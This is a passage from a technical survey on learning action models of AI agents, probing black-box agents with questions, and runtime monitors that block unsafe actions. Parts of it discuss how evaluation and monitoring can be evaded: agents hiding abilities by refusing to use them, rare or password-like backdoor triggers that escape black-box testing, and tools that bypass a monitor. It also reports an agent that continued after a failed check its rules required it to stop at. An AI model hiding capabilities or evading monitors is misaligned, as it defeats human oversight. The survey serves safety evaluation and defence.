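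- δ is the probability that the recordings are so unrepresentative that the model misses more than that.

The warehouse has six actions and three variables (the robot's place, its load and the people), and d is 3. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives 2,876 recordings, far more than a model with 12 states should need. The formula has to cover the least helpful recordings possible, so it is mainly useful for showing that the number grows in proportion to the number of variables and slightly faster than the number of actions.

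Both percentages concern missed tasks only. A plan from the learned model works even if the program has seen a single recording.

The bound also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, which matters when the planner reports that no plan exists. Stern and Juba show that if 90% of tasks are solvable and ε is 5%, up to 31% of these reports are wrong. No such figure can be given for a safety check, because nobody set the task "get the robot among people" while making the recordings.

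### Templates, numbers and conditional effects

The 2017 method learns about each action on each object separately, so a model learned from eight blocks does not apply to nine. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, apply the same rules to PDDL's templates, so one recorded drive from A to B counts as evidence about driving between any two places. The number of recordings needed no longer depends on the number of objects. In a small delivery example with trucks and packages, 324 recordings are enough for ε and δ of 5%. The method relies on all objects of a type behaving alike, so a truck with bad brakes needs its own type.

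In practice the program needed far fewer recordings. Juba and colleagues tested it on 12 domains from planning competitions, and it recovered the true model from one recording in 11 of them and from two in the other. An earlier algorithm, FAMA, needed at least as many recorded actions, and in one floor-painting task it needed 52 while the program needed 16. But the recordings were free of errors and came from a planner that had the true model. The experimenters also stopped when the learned model matched the true one, which someone learning a model of a real machine can't do because they have no true model to compare it with.

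Numbers require another approach, since a successful move at 60% charge is not direct evidence about 61%. In *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023) assume that each numeric condition is a linear inequality, so an action that is possible at two points is also possible everywhere between them. The learned model therefore allows the action within the convex hull of the recorded values, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. If the robot has entered the Aisle with 40%, 60% and 90% charge, the model allows it to enter with anything from 40% to 90%, but not with 95%.

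In a domain of simple counters, the model learned from 80 recordings never allowed an impossible action, but it allowed only 64% of the possible ones. PlanMiner, a competing program without the guarantee, allowed all the possible actions, but about 17% of the actions it allowed were impossible.

No safe learner can reliably learn certain natural limits, such as a comparison between two changing quantities (x ≤ y). The rule that a robot must have enough charge to get back to its charger has this form. New recordings can keep falling just outside the shape drawn around the old ones, so although the learned model stays safe, no fixed number of recordings ensures that it will cover most tasks.

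The same experiments show how false preconditions arise. In a crafting task based on Minecraft, the agent obtained a pogo stick only at the end of each recording, so every action in the learned model requires not having one. Taken literally, the model rules out every action once the agent has reached its goal. SAM would also have learned EO-1's false precondition for switching on the transceiver, because the simulator only showed a transceiver that was already on.

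Conditional effects are harder still, because an action that worked well in every recording can have a different effect in a case nobody recorded. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. Their algorithm, Conditional-SAM, allows an action only where its effects can be determined, so it withholds the medicine from any patient whose condition might still trigger an unseen reaction.

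The user has to state in advance how many facts can jointly trigger an effect. For 20 facts, 10 actions, and ε and δ both set to 5%, the bound is about 607,000 recordings if that number is one and 16.4 million if it is two. This exponential growth is provably unavoidable for any safe learner.

Mordoch, Scala and colleagues tested the algorithm on six domains. Planners using the learned models solved every test problem in three of them, 25% and 16% in two others, and none in the last. In the two domains where they solved only some problems, the learned models allowed at least 99% of the possible actions, but their preconditions were so complicated that the planners ran out of time or memory.

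### Lower and upper bounds on ability

In the version of the warehouse where people stay in the Aisle, the robot starts at the Dock, unloaded. If every recording shows the robot entering the Aisle only when it is empty, the robot cannot leave the Dock in the learned model. A search of that model would find no state in which the robot is among people, even though the real robot could drive into the Aisle while they are there.

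The hand-written model with a rule on entering gave the same result, but somebody had decided to add that rule. The learned model contains the condition because the robot had behaved well so far. It treats what an agent has not done as what the agent cannot do, so a search of the model becomes more reassuring but less informative the better the agent has behaved.

Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, solve this by learning two models from the same recordings. Their algorithm tracks every model that is consistent with the recordings. The *sound* model, which is the one SAM learns, contains only the transitions that all of these models share. The *complete* model contains every transition that appears in at least one of them. Because the true model is one of the consistent models, the agent can reach every state that is reachable in the sound model, and only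 states that are reachable in the complete one.

| | The search finds a plan | The search finds no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model (permits too little) | The agent can do it | Inconclusive |
| Complete model (permits too much) | Inconclusive | The agent cannot do it |

A safety check that tries to show that no plan exists therefore needs the complete model. With the two recordings above, that model lets the robot enter an occupied Aisle, because neither recording rules this out. The people may still be there afterwards. They may also be gone, because the Aisle was empty after both recorded moves and the program cannot rule out that entering empties it. The search finds the outcome in which the people are still there and reports a possible accident.

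Using the complete model to show what an agent can do gives the opposite false assurance. An emergency plan that works only in that model, such as one that relies on the robot's arrival to clear the Aisle, may fail when needed.

Successes can only make the sound model more permissive, so it takes failures to show that an action needs a precondition. The complete model starts by assuming that an action has no preconditions, and a failed attempt shows that at least one was not met. Suppose an interlock stops the wheels when the Aisle is occupied, and testers put a dummy there and command the robot to enter from the Dock. The move fails. Four candidate preconditions were left after the two successes, and three of them held during the test, so the unmet one must be "no people". The entrance from the Store needs its own test. If the move failed because the controller declined the command, however,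 the recording shows only what that controller does, and a different controller might still drive in.

If a listed action appears in no recording, the complete model allows it to happen at any time and change anything, so one such action makes every state reachable. The model also does not cover actions that nobody listed.

Aineto and Scala compared the two models on four planning domains, using a score that combines both kinds of error. The complete model generally did better early in learning, and the sound model often overtook it later. A combined score is the wrong measure for a claim that something is impossible, because that claim depends on the model never rejecting a possible transition, even if it raises many false alarms. Aineto and Scala could also collect failures easily, by trying random actions in a simulator. The blocks domain had 882 failures and 66 successes. A well-run warehouse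 would have more successes than failures, because its staff try to prevent the attempts that would show what the robot cannot do.

### Hidden facts, wrong readings and outside events

The guarantees so far assume that the recordings show every fact in every state. Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, allow some facts to be hidden some of the time. Their simpler algorithm uses a fact only when it is visible both before and after an action. Suppose a recording shows that a lamp was off before an action, but the lamp is hidden afterwards. The recording shows that the action doesn't require the lamp to be on, but not whether the action switched it on, so a model that allowed the action with the lamp off might predict the wrong state.

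The number of recordings needed then grows by a factor of 1/η, where η is the lowest probability that a fact that would rule out a false precondition is visible both times. If each fact is independently visible half the time, η is one quarter, and the program needs four times as many recordings. A second algorithm also uses the partial evidence. If the lamp was off before two actions, hidden between them and on at the end, at least one of the two actions must switch it on. The algorithm searches for plans that work whichever action does so.

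Le and colleagues show that if a fact is always hidden, no safe model can allow any action, since each action might require the fact or its opposite. This is inconvenient but not dangerous, but leaving a fact out of the vocabulary altogether is worse. Suppose a robot moves only when a key is in its control panel, and the key was in place throughout the recordings. The program allows nothing if "key inserted" is listed but always hidden, whereas if the fact is not listed, the program allows the move and the plan fails when someone removes the key. Most learning methods have this weakness. According to *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026), symbolic methods may tolerate hidden or noisy states, but nearly all of them assume that the observations reveal every type of fact.

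Wrong readings break the guarantee more directly. If a sensor once reports that the robot is not at the Dock just before it enters the Aisle from there, the first rule removes "at the Dock" from the list of preconditions, and SAM never restores it. Juba and colleagues expect that an extended version could handle random errors at known rates, although the model would then be safe only with high probability. For actions with random outcomes, *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) guarantees a success rate close to or above that of the agents in the recordings, so if those agents often failed, the guarantee allows frequent failure too.

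Newer methods can use messier data but are less cautious than SAM. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) learns from images by choosing the action model and image reader that together make the recordings most likely, but the most likely model can still permit an impossible action. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) handles noisy observations and conditional effects, but its program learns by trying actions before their effects are known.

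The rules also treat every change as an effect of the recorded action. If a worker follows the robot into the Aisle during a recording, SAM learns a model in which entering the Aisle makes people appear. Aineto and Scala's algorithm can detect this kind of mistake when a later recording, in which nobody follows the robot, contradicts the first and leaves no consistent model. It cannot tell whether the cause was a faulty sensor, an outside event or a kind of action that its models cannot express.

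An engineer can avoid the false effect by recording people's movements as actions too. But if no recording shows a person entering the Aisle while the robot is there, the sound model keeps "the robot is not in the Aisle" as a precondition for people to enter. A search of that model therefore misses the accident that happens when someone enters while the robot is there.

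## Finding out what an unfamiliar agent can do by questioning it

A recording covers only the situations that happened to come up. An assessor who can give the agent instructions can set up the missing ones, such as an occupied Aisle, and watch what the agent does. Since 2019, Pulkit Verma, Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues at Arizona State University have built a series of programs that question an agent in this way and write an action model from its answers. The programs treat the agent as a black box, so the assessor sees what it does but not its code or weights.

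In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) gave their program a list of the agent's instructions, a simulator for the agent to run in, and a vocabulary of facts that the user understands. Each fact comes with a test for whether it holds in a given simulator state. A question is a starting state and a plan. The agent tries to carry out the plan in the simulator, and the answer is the number of steps it completed and the state it ended in.

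### Two tests for one fact and one action

Take the fact "people in the Aisle" and the action of entering the Aisle from the Dock. Before the action, the fact may have to be true, have to be false, or be irrelevant. The action may then make it true, make it false, or leave it alone. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 candidates, but two of them are redundant. For example, an action that requires people and makes people present behaves exactly like one that requires people and leaves them there. If the robot meets every other precondition, the remaining seven candidates predict the following:

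| People beforehand | Effect on people | Test with an occupied Aisle | Test with an empty Aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | None | Enters, people there | Does not enter |
| Required | They leave | Enters, nobody there | Does not enter |
| Must be absent | None | Does not enter | Enters, nobody there |
| Must be absent | They appear | Does not enter | Enters, people there |
| Irrelevant | None | Enters, people there | Enters, nobody there |
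| Irrelevant | They appear | Enters, people there | Enters, people there |
| Irrelevant | They leave | Enters, nobody there | Enters, nobody there |

No two rows have the same results in both tests, so the two tests together identify the right candidate. A robot with an interlock fits the third row, and a robot that would drive into a crowd fits the fifth. Only the test with an occupied Aisle distinguishes these two robots, because both enter an empty one. The recordings in the previous section all started with an empty Aisle, so they could not distinguish them.

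The warehouse has five facts and six actions, which form 30 pairs and allow 7³⁰ (about 2 × 10²⁵) possible models. The program avoids listing them all by considering one fact in one precondition or effect at a time and leaving the rest of the model blank. When an answer contradicts a candidate, the program discards every model containing that candidate. The number of questions therefore grows only in proportion to the number of pairs.

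The program uses an ordinary planner to find questions. It gives the planner a task in which two candidate models run side by side from the same state. The goal is to reach a point where the models predict different states or only one of them allows the next action. Any plan that reaches this goal is a question that distinguishes the two models.

A failed step is harder to interpret. If the robot doesn't enter the occupied Aisle, the people may have stopped it, or it may be unable to enter while loaded. The program then looks for a state in which the same move succeeds and checks the differences between the two states one at a time.

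Verma and colleagues prove that this process always finishes and that every model it returns behaves exactly like the agent's own. For the proof, they assume that the agent's model is deterministic, with simple lists of preconditions and effects, all of which the vocabulary can express. In tests on ten domains from planning competitions, the number of questions ranged from 17 for a robot that carries balls between rooms to 535 for the card game Freecell.

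### Actions and capabilities

In these tests the assessor dictates every step, so the model describes the agent's basic actions. Users often care more about the agent's capabilities, which are the results its planning or learned policy can reliably achieve. In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, for example, the player's actions are keystrokes, while "defeat the monster" is a capability. A software update can change an agent's capabilities without changing its actions.

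Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, find capabilities as follows:

1. Give the agent random tasks and record the states it passes through.
2. Translate the states into the user's vocabulary, and merge neighbouring ones that now look the same.
3. Treat each remaining change as a candidate capability, with variables in place of particular objects.
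4. Complete each capability's preconditions and effects with questions that separate the candidates, as before.

The agent doesn't know the names of these capabilities, so each question gives it a series of states and tests whether it can get from each one to the next. The guarantees assume that the agent can move freely between any two underlying states that the vocabulary describes identically. If the vocabulary omits battery charge, a warehouse robot with a flat battery looks the same as one with a full battery, and the assumption fails unless the robot can recharge itself.

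The experiments used four grid games, including the Zelda-like one and one about cooking pasta. Some agents searched for a way to reach each state, and others followed a hand-coded policy. The policy agents had to be asked more questions in almost every case, because many of the requested routes did not fit their policies.

A capability model is limited as evidence of safety because it describes what the agent will do with its present software, not what it is unable to do. When asked to reach a state, an agent fails if its current policy doesn't lead there, even if its actions would allow it to get there. A cautious warehouse robot might have no capability to enter an occupied aisle, then gain one in the next software update with the same wheels and commands.

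The group also tested whether people find the capability descriptions useful. They recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and explained the rules of the Zelda-like game. Half read descriptions of the keystrokes, and the other half read descriptions of six capabilities that the program had found. Each person then answered five multiple-choice questions. For each one, they saw two pictures of the game and had to choose which sequence of keystrokes or capabilities would lead from one to the other.

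After removing unreliable responses, Verma and colleagues analysed those of 84 participants, 41 in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. The capability group answered all five questions significantly faster and got more of them right. The comparison favoured this group, since one capability stands for many keystrokes and some of the keystroke answers were 13 keys long. A list of capabilities written by hand might have helped just as much. In a separate exercise, everyone in the capability group chose the right summary for four of the six descriptions, but 16% summarised picking up the key as breaking it. None of the questions required participants to spot something dangerous that the agent might do, which would have been a more relevant test for safety.

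### Agents with uncertain outcomes

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extended the method to agents whose instructions don't always have the same result. In its example, a café robot that tries to pick up an item succeeds 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time, and does nothing the remaining 10%. A fixed plan would fail after an unexpected result, so each question is now a policy, which the agent runs several times. The program first works out which outcomes are possible and then estimates their probabilities from how often they occur. The capability names have to come from the agent's instruction set.

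The learned model converges to the true one under these conditions:

- The vocabulary contains all the facts that the true model uses.
- For each capability, there is a state from which the assessor can tell all the outcomes apart. (If the robot's battery is already flat, for example, losing its charge looks the same as doing nothing.)
- The number of runs per question grows without limit.
- The assessor can observe every fact, and nothing changes except through the agent.

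The last condition excludes the case where the worker walks in behind the robot. The experiments also used only five runs per question. An outcome with a 1% probability has a 95% chance of not appearing in five runs, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The program combines the runs from all its questions, so it is more likely to detect rare outcomes of capabilities it tests often, but rare accidents are still the outcomes it is most likely to miss.

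The group compared their method with GLIB, an earlier program that learns a model by setting distant goals and trying to reach them. They tested both on four simulated agents, including a car driver and a lift controller. Their method needed at most 4% as many samples as one version of GLIB to match the accuracy at which that version levelled off. GLIB did marginally better on a warehouse robot with only two capabilities, one of them deterministic. The new method also learned an accurate model of a simulated café robot with a jointed arm, but GLIB could not run on that robot.

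### Testing again after an update

Questioning an agent from scratch after every update is slow. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) describes a method that starts from the model of the old version and a short recording of the new version's behavior, and asks only about what may have changed. In the paper's example, a planetary rover could collect a rock sample with a half-charged battery, but after an update it needs a full one. Mission planners who don't know about the change would struggle to collect enough samples.

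The recording shows a new ability if the agent does something that is impossible in the old model. A recording of successes doesn't directly show a lost ability, so the method requires a mode in which the agent always takes the shortest route to its goal. If that route is longer than the shortest plan in the old model, some step of the plan has probably stopped working. The program then questions the agent about the first action where the route differs from the plan.

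The experiments covered six planning domains and used a single recording of ten actions for each. When half of the model had changed, differential assessment needed 61 questions for a domain with planetary rovers, while the 2019 method needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. In the smallest domain, they needed an average of 6.5 and 15 questions. But the 2019 method eventually learns the whole model correctly, and differential assessment often doesn't, because it never asks about changes that leave no sign in the recording. In one domain, its accuracy could fall below 70% when more than half of the model had changed.

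Those unnoticed changes may be the most important ones for safety. Suppose an update disables the interlock that keeps the warehouse robot out of an occupied aisle. Ten recorded steps through an empty aisle are consistent with the old model, so the program keeps the precondition "no people" and doesn't test it. A better way to save time would be to retest first the facts the safety argument relies on. For example, an assessor could retest the interlock and the gate after every update, whatever the recording shows.

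### Questioning language-model agents

*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to language-model agents. Its program, PCML, gives the agent an instruction such as "put the green block on the yellow one" and records what happens, including any side effects. PCML discovers the capabilities itself from the changes it detects in the simulator.

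PCML keeps two models that both fit the results so far. The pessimistic model describes only the states in which the agent has already tried a capability. In the optimistic model, untested states give outcomes that the agent has already produced elsewhere. PCML searches for a sequence of instructions on which the two models disagree, and the agent's behaviour when it follows them shows which model is wrong.

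One of the agents used GPT-4.1-mini to move around a small grid with locked doors, a key and lava tiles. According to the learned model, the agent had a 10% chance of success when told to go to the north-west quarter, and as a side effect it unnecessarily picked up the key and opened a door. It could usually fetch the key when it started from the north-west, but failed when it started near the key. Another agent used Llama-3.1-8B to control a simulated robot arm. When told to put the green block on the yellow one, it succeeded about 6% of the time and picked up the entire tower 40% of the time. Both language models are far weaker than those available in late 2026, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the results show that the method can find failures and side effects that a user would not expect.

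PCML's models had about 60% less error than models learned from random instructions for the grid agent, and 20% less for the robot arm. Bramblett and colleagues removed the conditions under which an agent fails to do what it intended before they measured the error. The figures therefore leave out these failures, where many accidents would occur.

They also prove that once the two models agree, both match the agent's true model, provided that the vocabulary can express it and testing has produced every possible outcome in every state. The second condition is hard to meet. Unlike Aineto and Scala's complete model, PCML's two models contain only outcomes that have occurred in testing. PCML can therefore show that an agent does something dangerous, but searching its models cannot prove that the agent is unable to do so.

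### When answers and actions differ

All of these experiments took place in simulators, with a vocabulary that the experimenters supplied. They are good evidence that the programs choose informative questions, but they don't establish whether the answers also describe the agent in the real world.

An assessor could ask an agent what it thinks would happen if it carried out a plan. Verma and colleagues consider this for agents that can reliably predict the results of their own actions, and note that the model would then reflect the agent's assessment of itself. Running the plan in a simulator is more reliable, because the simulator determines the outcome and the agent can't fake an ability it lacks. However, the agent can still hide an ability by refusing to use it, and the program would record the refusal as an unmet precondition.

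A success is therefore strong evidence that the agent can do something, at least in the simulator, while a failure is weaker evidence that it cannot. To rule out an ability, an assessor would have to bypass the agent's controller and send commands directly to the simulated wheels. Repeating questions would also help. The 2019 program reuses its saved answer when a question comes up again, so it would not detect a change in the agent's behaviour.

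An agent may also act differently in use without hiding anything, because it meets situations that were rare in testing. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Vishal Srivastava (2026) considers behaviour set off by a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use. If the trigger appears in one test in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it. Srivastava proves that no analysis of such tests can reliably estimate the risk in use. If the trigger works like a secret password, then under standard cryptographic assumptions, choosing the questions cleverly doesn't help either.

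### When the vocabulary lacks the dangerous fact

A fact in the vocabulary can still be poorly defined. Verma and colleagues give the example of a simulator in which block a counts as "on" block b whenever a is directly above b, so a block hanging from a robot's gripper is "on" the one below. Bramblett and colleagues recorded only which quarter of the grid the agent was in, so their records do not show how close it came to the lava.

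If the program's vocabulary lacks the fact "people in the Aisle", the program could get a truthful answer to every question and still return a model in which no search can find the accident.

An interlock may give assessors a warning sign, because the same question then gets different answers depending on whether the simulator has put people in the Aisle. A program that expects uncertain outcomes might record this as a move that sometimes fails by chance, but an attentive assessor could look for the cause. A robot without an interlock is more dangerous, but it enters every time, so its answers are consistent and the missing fact is harder to notice. Assessors need to start from a list of possible accidents, as the engineers of EO-1 did, and make sure that the vocabulary can describe each one.

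## Monitoring an agent while it acts

Even a thoroughly tested agent may later meet a situation that no test included. A runtime monitor needs to check only the run in progress, so it can use models far too large to search exhaustively. It also receives readings from the real system, so it can detect some gaps in the model that no search of the model would find.

### Three checks from one model

An action model gives a monitor three things to check:

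- **Applicability:** before an action, do its preconditions hold?
- **Effects:** after the action, has the state changed as the model predicts?
- **Remaining plan:** can the rest of the plan still reach the goal from here?

The planning system SIADEX makes all three checks, according to *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014). Engineers generated checks from the planner's model on Earth Observing-1, and these mainly tested whether actions were applicable.

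An effect check can be narrow or broad. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) pairs an action with a short function that returns true or false. After the action that reads a data file, the function tests only whether the result is a table of data, so a table from the wrong file would pass. If the test fails, the system replans.

A monitor that checks only an action's predicted effects also misses the worker who walks into the Aisle behind the robot. The predicted effects of the robot's move are "in the Aisle" and "not at the Dock", and both are true. To detect the worker, the monitor must compare the whole predicted state with the whole observed state, including the facts that should not have changed, and this takes more sensing. The system in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) saves effort by sensing only the effects of the latest action and any facts that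 would allow a better plan, so it could miss the worker.

The remaining-plan check uses regression, the same backwards calculation that compilers use for trajectory constraints. Let C be the facts that must hold after action a. If a makes none of them false, the facts that must hold before it are

(C \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

where pre(a) is the set of a's preconditions. In other words, the monitor removes whatever the action will provide and adds whatever the action needs. Suppose the warehouse robot is at the Store with a load, and its plan has two steps left: enter the Aisle, then leave it for the Dock. The monitor starts from the goal and works up from the bottom of this table.

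| Point in the plan | What must hold for the plan to succeed |
|---|---|
| Before entering the Aisle | At the Store, loaded, no people in the Aisle |
| Before leaving the Aisle | In the Aisle, loaded |
| At the end (the goal) | At the Dock, loaded |

Suppose the load falls off as the robot enters the Aisle. A narrow effect check passes because the robot is where the model predicts, and the applicability check passes because the next move requires only that the robot be in the Aisle. The remaining-plan check fails at once because "loaded" is missing and no remaining step provides it.

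An agent can use the same conditions to tell whether it can resume its plan after an unexpected change. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) compares the new state with the condition for each point in the plan, and the agent resumes from a point whose condition is met. For example, if someone has already loaded the robot by hand, the robot can skip the loading step.

An agent can detect problems early by checking the preconditions of later steps, but constant sensing uses a lot of resources. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) treats what to monitor, and when, as a decision problem that weighs the resources used by checking against the value of an early warning. Solving this problem exactly is impractical for any nontrivial plan, so the method solves it for each precondition separately and combines the solutions.

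A plan that can still succeed may break a limit on the way. To cover "never among people", the monitor has to add that limit to the condition at every point, so the middle row would also require an Aisle without people. The check also needs a plan, and many language-model agents choose one tool call at a time, so there is no remaining plan to check.

### Blocking an action before it happens

A monitor that only reports violations may report them too late. Computer security has an older design for preventing them, the reference monitor, a trusted component that every relevant action must pass through and that the agent cannot bypass. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe its cycle for an agent that calls software tools:

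1. Intercept the proposed action before it runs.
2. Project the next state, using a model of what the action does.
3. Evaluate the rule in the projected state.
4. If the rule allows that state, run the action and record the new state. Otherwise block the action, discard the projection and send the agent an explanation, so that it can try something else.

With an action model, step 2 is the usual state update. If the robot proposes to enter an occupied Aisle, the projected state has both the robot and people in the Aisle, so the monitor blocks the move. If the Aisle is empty, the monitor allows the move. The monitor can observe the worker entering later but can't block the entry, because it only checks the robot's actions. Connecting the monitor to the gate's lock would let it block the worker's entry too.

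Step 4 records a predicted state. If an action fails halfway and the monitor doesn't check the action's effects, the record is wrong from then on, and the monitor will evaluate every later action from a state that the agent is not in.

### What blocking can and cannot enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps taken so far and can respond only by stopping the system. The monitor observes a single run, so it must be possible to judge each run without knowing what would have happened in others. It cannot observe future steps, so it must stop a run that is unacceptable now, even if a later step would have made the run acceptable. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

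Rules that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*. If a run breaks one, it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo the violation. One of Schneider's examples is "Send no messages after reading a file." The monitor only needs to record whether the system has read a file, then stop the system at its first later attempt to send a message.

A monitor that can only block actions cannot make an agent take a required action later. In another of Schneider's examples, after a customer pays for a service, a monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide it, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. Likewise, a monitor can enforce "inspect before entering the Aisle" but not "after entering, eventually leave". No finite history breaks the second rule, since the robot might still leave, and blocking its moves would only keep it there. Blocking could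 not have prevented the Remote Agent's failure to turn off the ion engine either, because there was no wrong command to block.

A monitor can detect a missed deadline but can't always prevent one. A rule that gives the robot 60 seconds to leave is a safety property, because anyone can see when it has been broken, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. Schneider points out that the same rule is enforceable if the limit is counted in execution steps, because the monitor can halt the system before it takes one step too many. Halting the robot satisfies the rule as worded but doesn't help a person waiting behind the gate.

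*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that a monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the program, including some that are not safety properties. For example, it could hold back a payment until the seller has delivered. Holding actions back works well for messages and payments, which a computer can store and release later, but less well for a robot's movements.

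Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that what gets through always obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it leaves the behaviour of compliant runs unchanged. A monitor that blocks everything is sound for most limits, but it is useless because it also blocks compliant runs. Many evaluations of monitors in effect measure how far a system falls short of each requirement.

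All these results assume that the monitor sees every relevant action and that the agent can't tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule protects only against those its author identified.

### Rules about the history of a run

An agent can break a rule through steps that are each harmless on their own. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software that processes dashcam video. One tool estimates how the camera moved, and another uses that estimate to pick out moving objects. The agent was required to validate each intermediate result before using it, but it validated only the final output. Every call looked fine, even though the pedestrian detection used an unchecked estimate of the camera's motion.

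VIGIL enforces rules of this type for "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools that companies publish for language-model agents. It works in three stages:

1. It converts the agent's tool calls into an ordered list of events, each with its action, inputs, output and success or failure.
2. A language model translates the skill's written rules into a small formal language, with forms such as "A never happens", "B before A" and "B after A". A rule can also require both events to concern the same object.
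3. A constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, tests each rule against the list.

For the dashcam rule, the solver checks whether the estimate the agent is about to use was validated earlier. It was not, so the conditions contradict each other, and the solver identifies the call responsible. The language model drafts the rules but is not used to check whether the agent follows them.

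Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which check one call at a time, and with a language model that read the whole run.

| System | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |

VIGIL's lead almost disappeared on two other benchmarks, where a single action usually reveals the violation. Its advantage therefore seems to come from tracking the history.

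VIGIL's errors came from observing the agent's actions and translating the rules. In one missed case, the agent ran a script that made an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file, but VIGIL recorded only the event "run script", not what the script did. In one false alarm, a skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk". The solver correctly applied the translated rule and flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

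VIGIL's false-alarm rate of 10% would be a bigger problem where violations are rarer than in the test, in which nearly half of the runs contained them. If only 1 run in 100 contained a violation, and both error rates stayed the same, about 91% of VIGIL's alerts would be false. In a separate study of 216 runs with published skills, 34 of VIGIL's 44 alerts were correct. One of the correct alerts concerned a skill from the software company Databricks that required agents to stop if a command-line tool was missing or out of date. The agent's version check failed, but the agent continued.

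VIGIL blocks actions that are forbidden or lack a prerequisite as they come up, but it checks rules that require B after A only when the run ends, as expected from Schneider's result. For each run, the solver takes about 0.3 seconds and the translation about 4 seconds. A company could avoid the repeated translation time by translating each skill once.

These tests measured detection in recordings, so they don't show what an agent does after a block. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) let the run continue after a block. Their monitor tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the rules permit the result. In one scenario, an agent arranges a medical flight whose cargo field looks harmless but whose free-text description mentions ammunition. To refuse the flight,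 the monitor has to combine that text with the aircraft's location and its earlier grant of protected status. A planner that did not know the rules broke them in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. In four out of five missions where the monitor refused something, the planner still found a compliant way to finish. The researchers wrote both the world and the rules, and they report that the protection fails if some tools bypass the monitor or if someone can forge the evidence.

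### When the monitor is unsure of the facts

A monitor with a correct rule can still make the wrong decision if its record of the state is wrong. It might let a robot enter an occupied aisle because a sensor missed a worker, or block a harmless move because the sensor mistook a pallet for a person.

One cautious approach is to allow an action only if its preconditions hold in every state consistent with the evidence. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) does this by regression. It negates the precondition and works backwards through all the actions and observations so far to get a condition on the initial state. A solver then looks for a possible initial state that meets this condition. If there is none, the precondition must be true now. This conclusion can be wrong if the model is incomplete. For example, if the model leaves out people's movements,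 an hour-old observation of an empty aisle still counts as proof that the aisle is empty.

The evidence is often only a probability, such as a classifier's estimate that a message contains confidential information. The simplest method is to convert each estimate to a yes or no at a threshold, but this discards information. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent is about to send an outside service a text that draws on two messages. The classifier gives a 45% chance that one is confidential and a 25% chance that the other is. A 50% threshold would treat both as safe, but the chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

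The monitor keeps the probabilities and computes an upper bound on the risk without assuming that the events are independent. Suppose an agent redacts file A, combines it with file B and sends the result to another company. A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. Sensitive information leaks if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

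| Assumption | A sensitive and redaction fails | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2% |
| Worst case | At most 10% | 10% + 20% = 30% |

In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive files, and never when B is sensitive. If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, a monitor that assumes independence lets the file through. That assumption is poor because a tool that overlooks a certain kind of secret once will probably overlook it again.

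The exact worst case takes exponentially long to compute, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation and prove that it never underestimates the worst case. On sequences of shell commands, with a risk limit of 20%, it blocked every action whose worst-case risk was above the limit and no others. A method that assumed independence blocked 60% of the actions above the limit. The average check took 0.2 seconds. But they generated the probabilities at random and judged the approximation against the exact worst case, so the test shows that the approximation is accurate but doesn't show whether it stops real leaks. They also left out the more complicated tasks, for which they could not compute the exact answer.

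The bound becomes less useful as a run gets longer. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, and the monitor would block every attempt to share the result. The method also assumes that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail, which is doubtful for a classifier that reads text from strangers.

### Predicting violations

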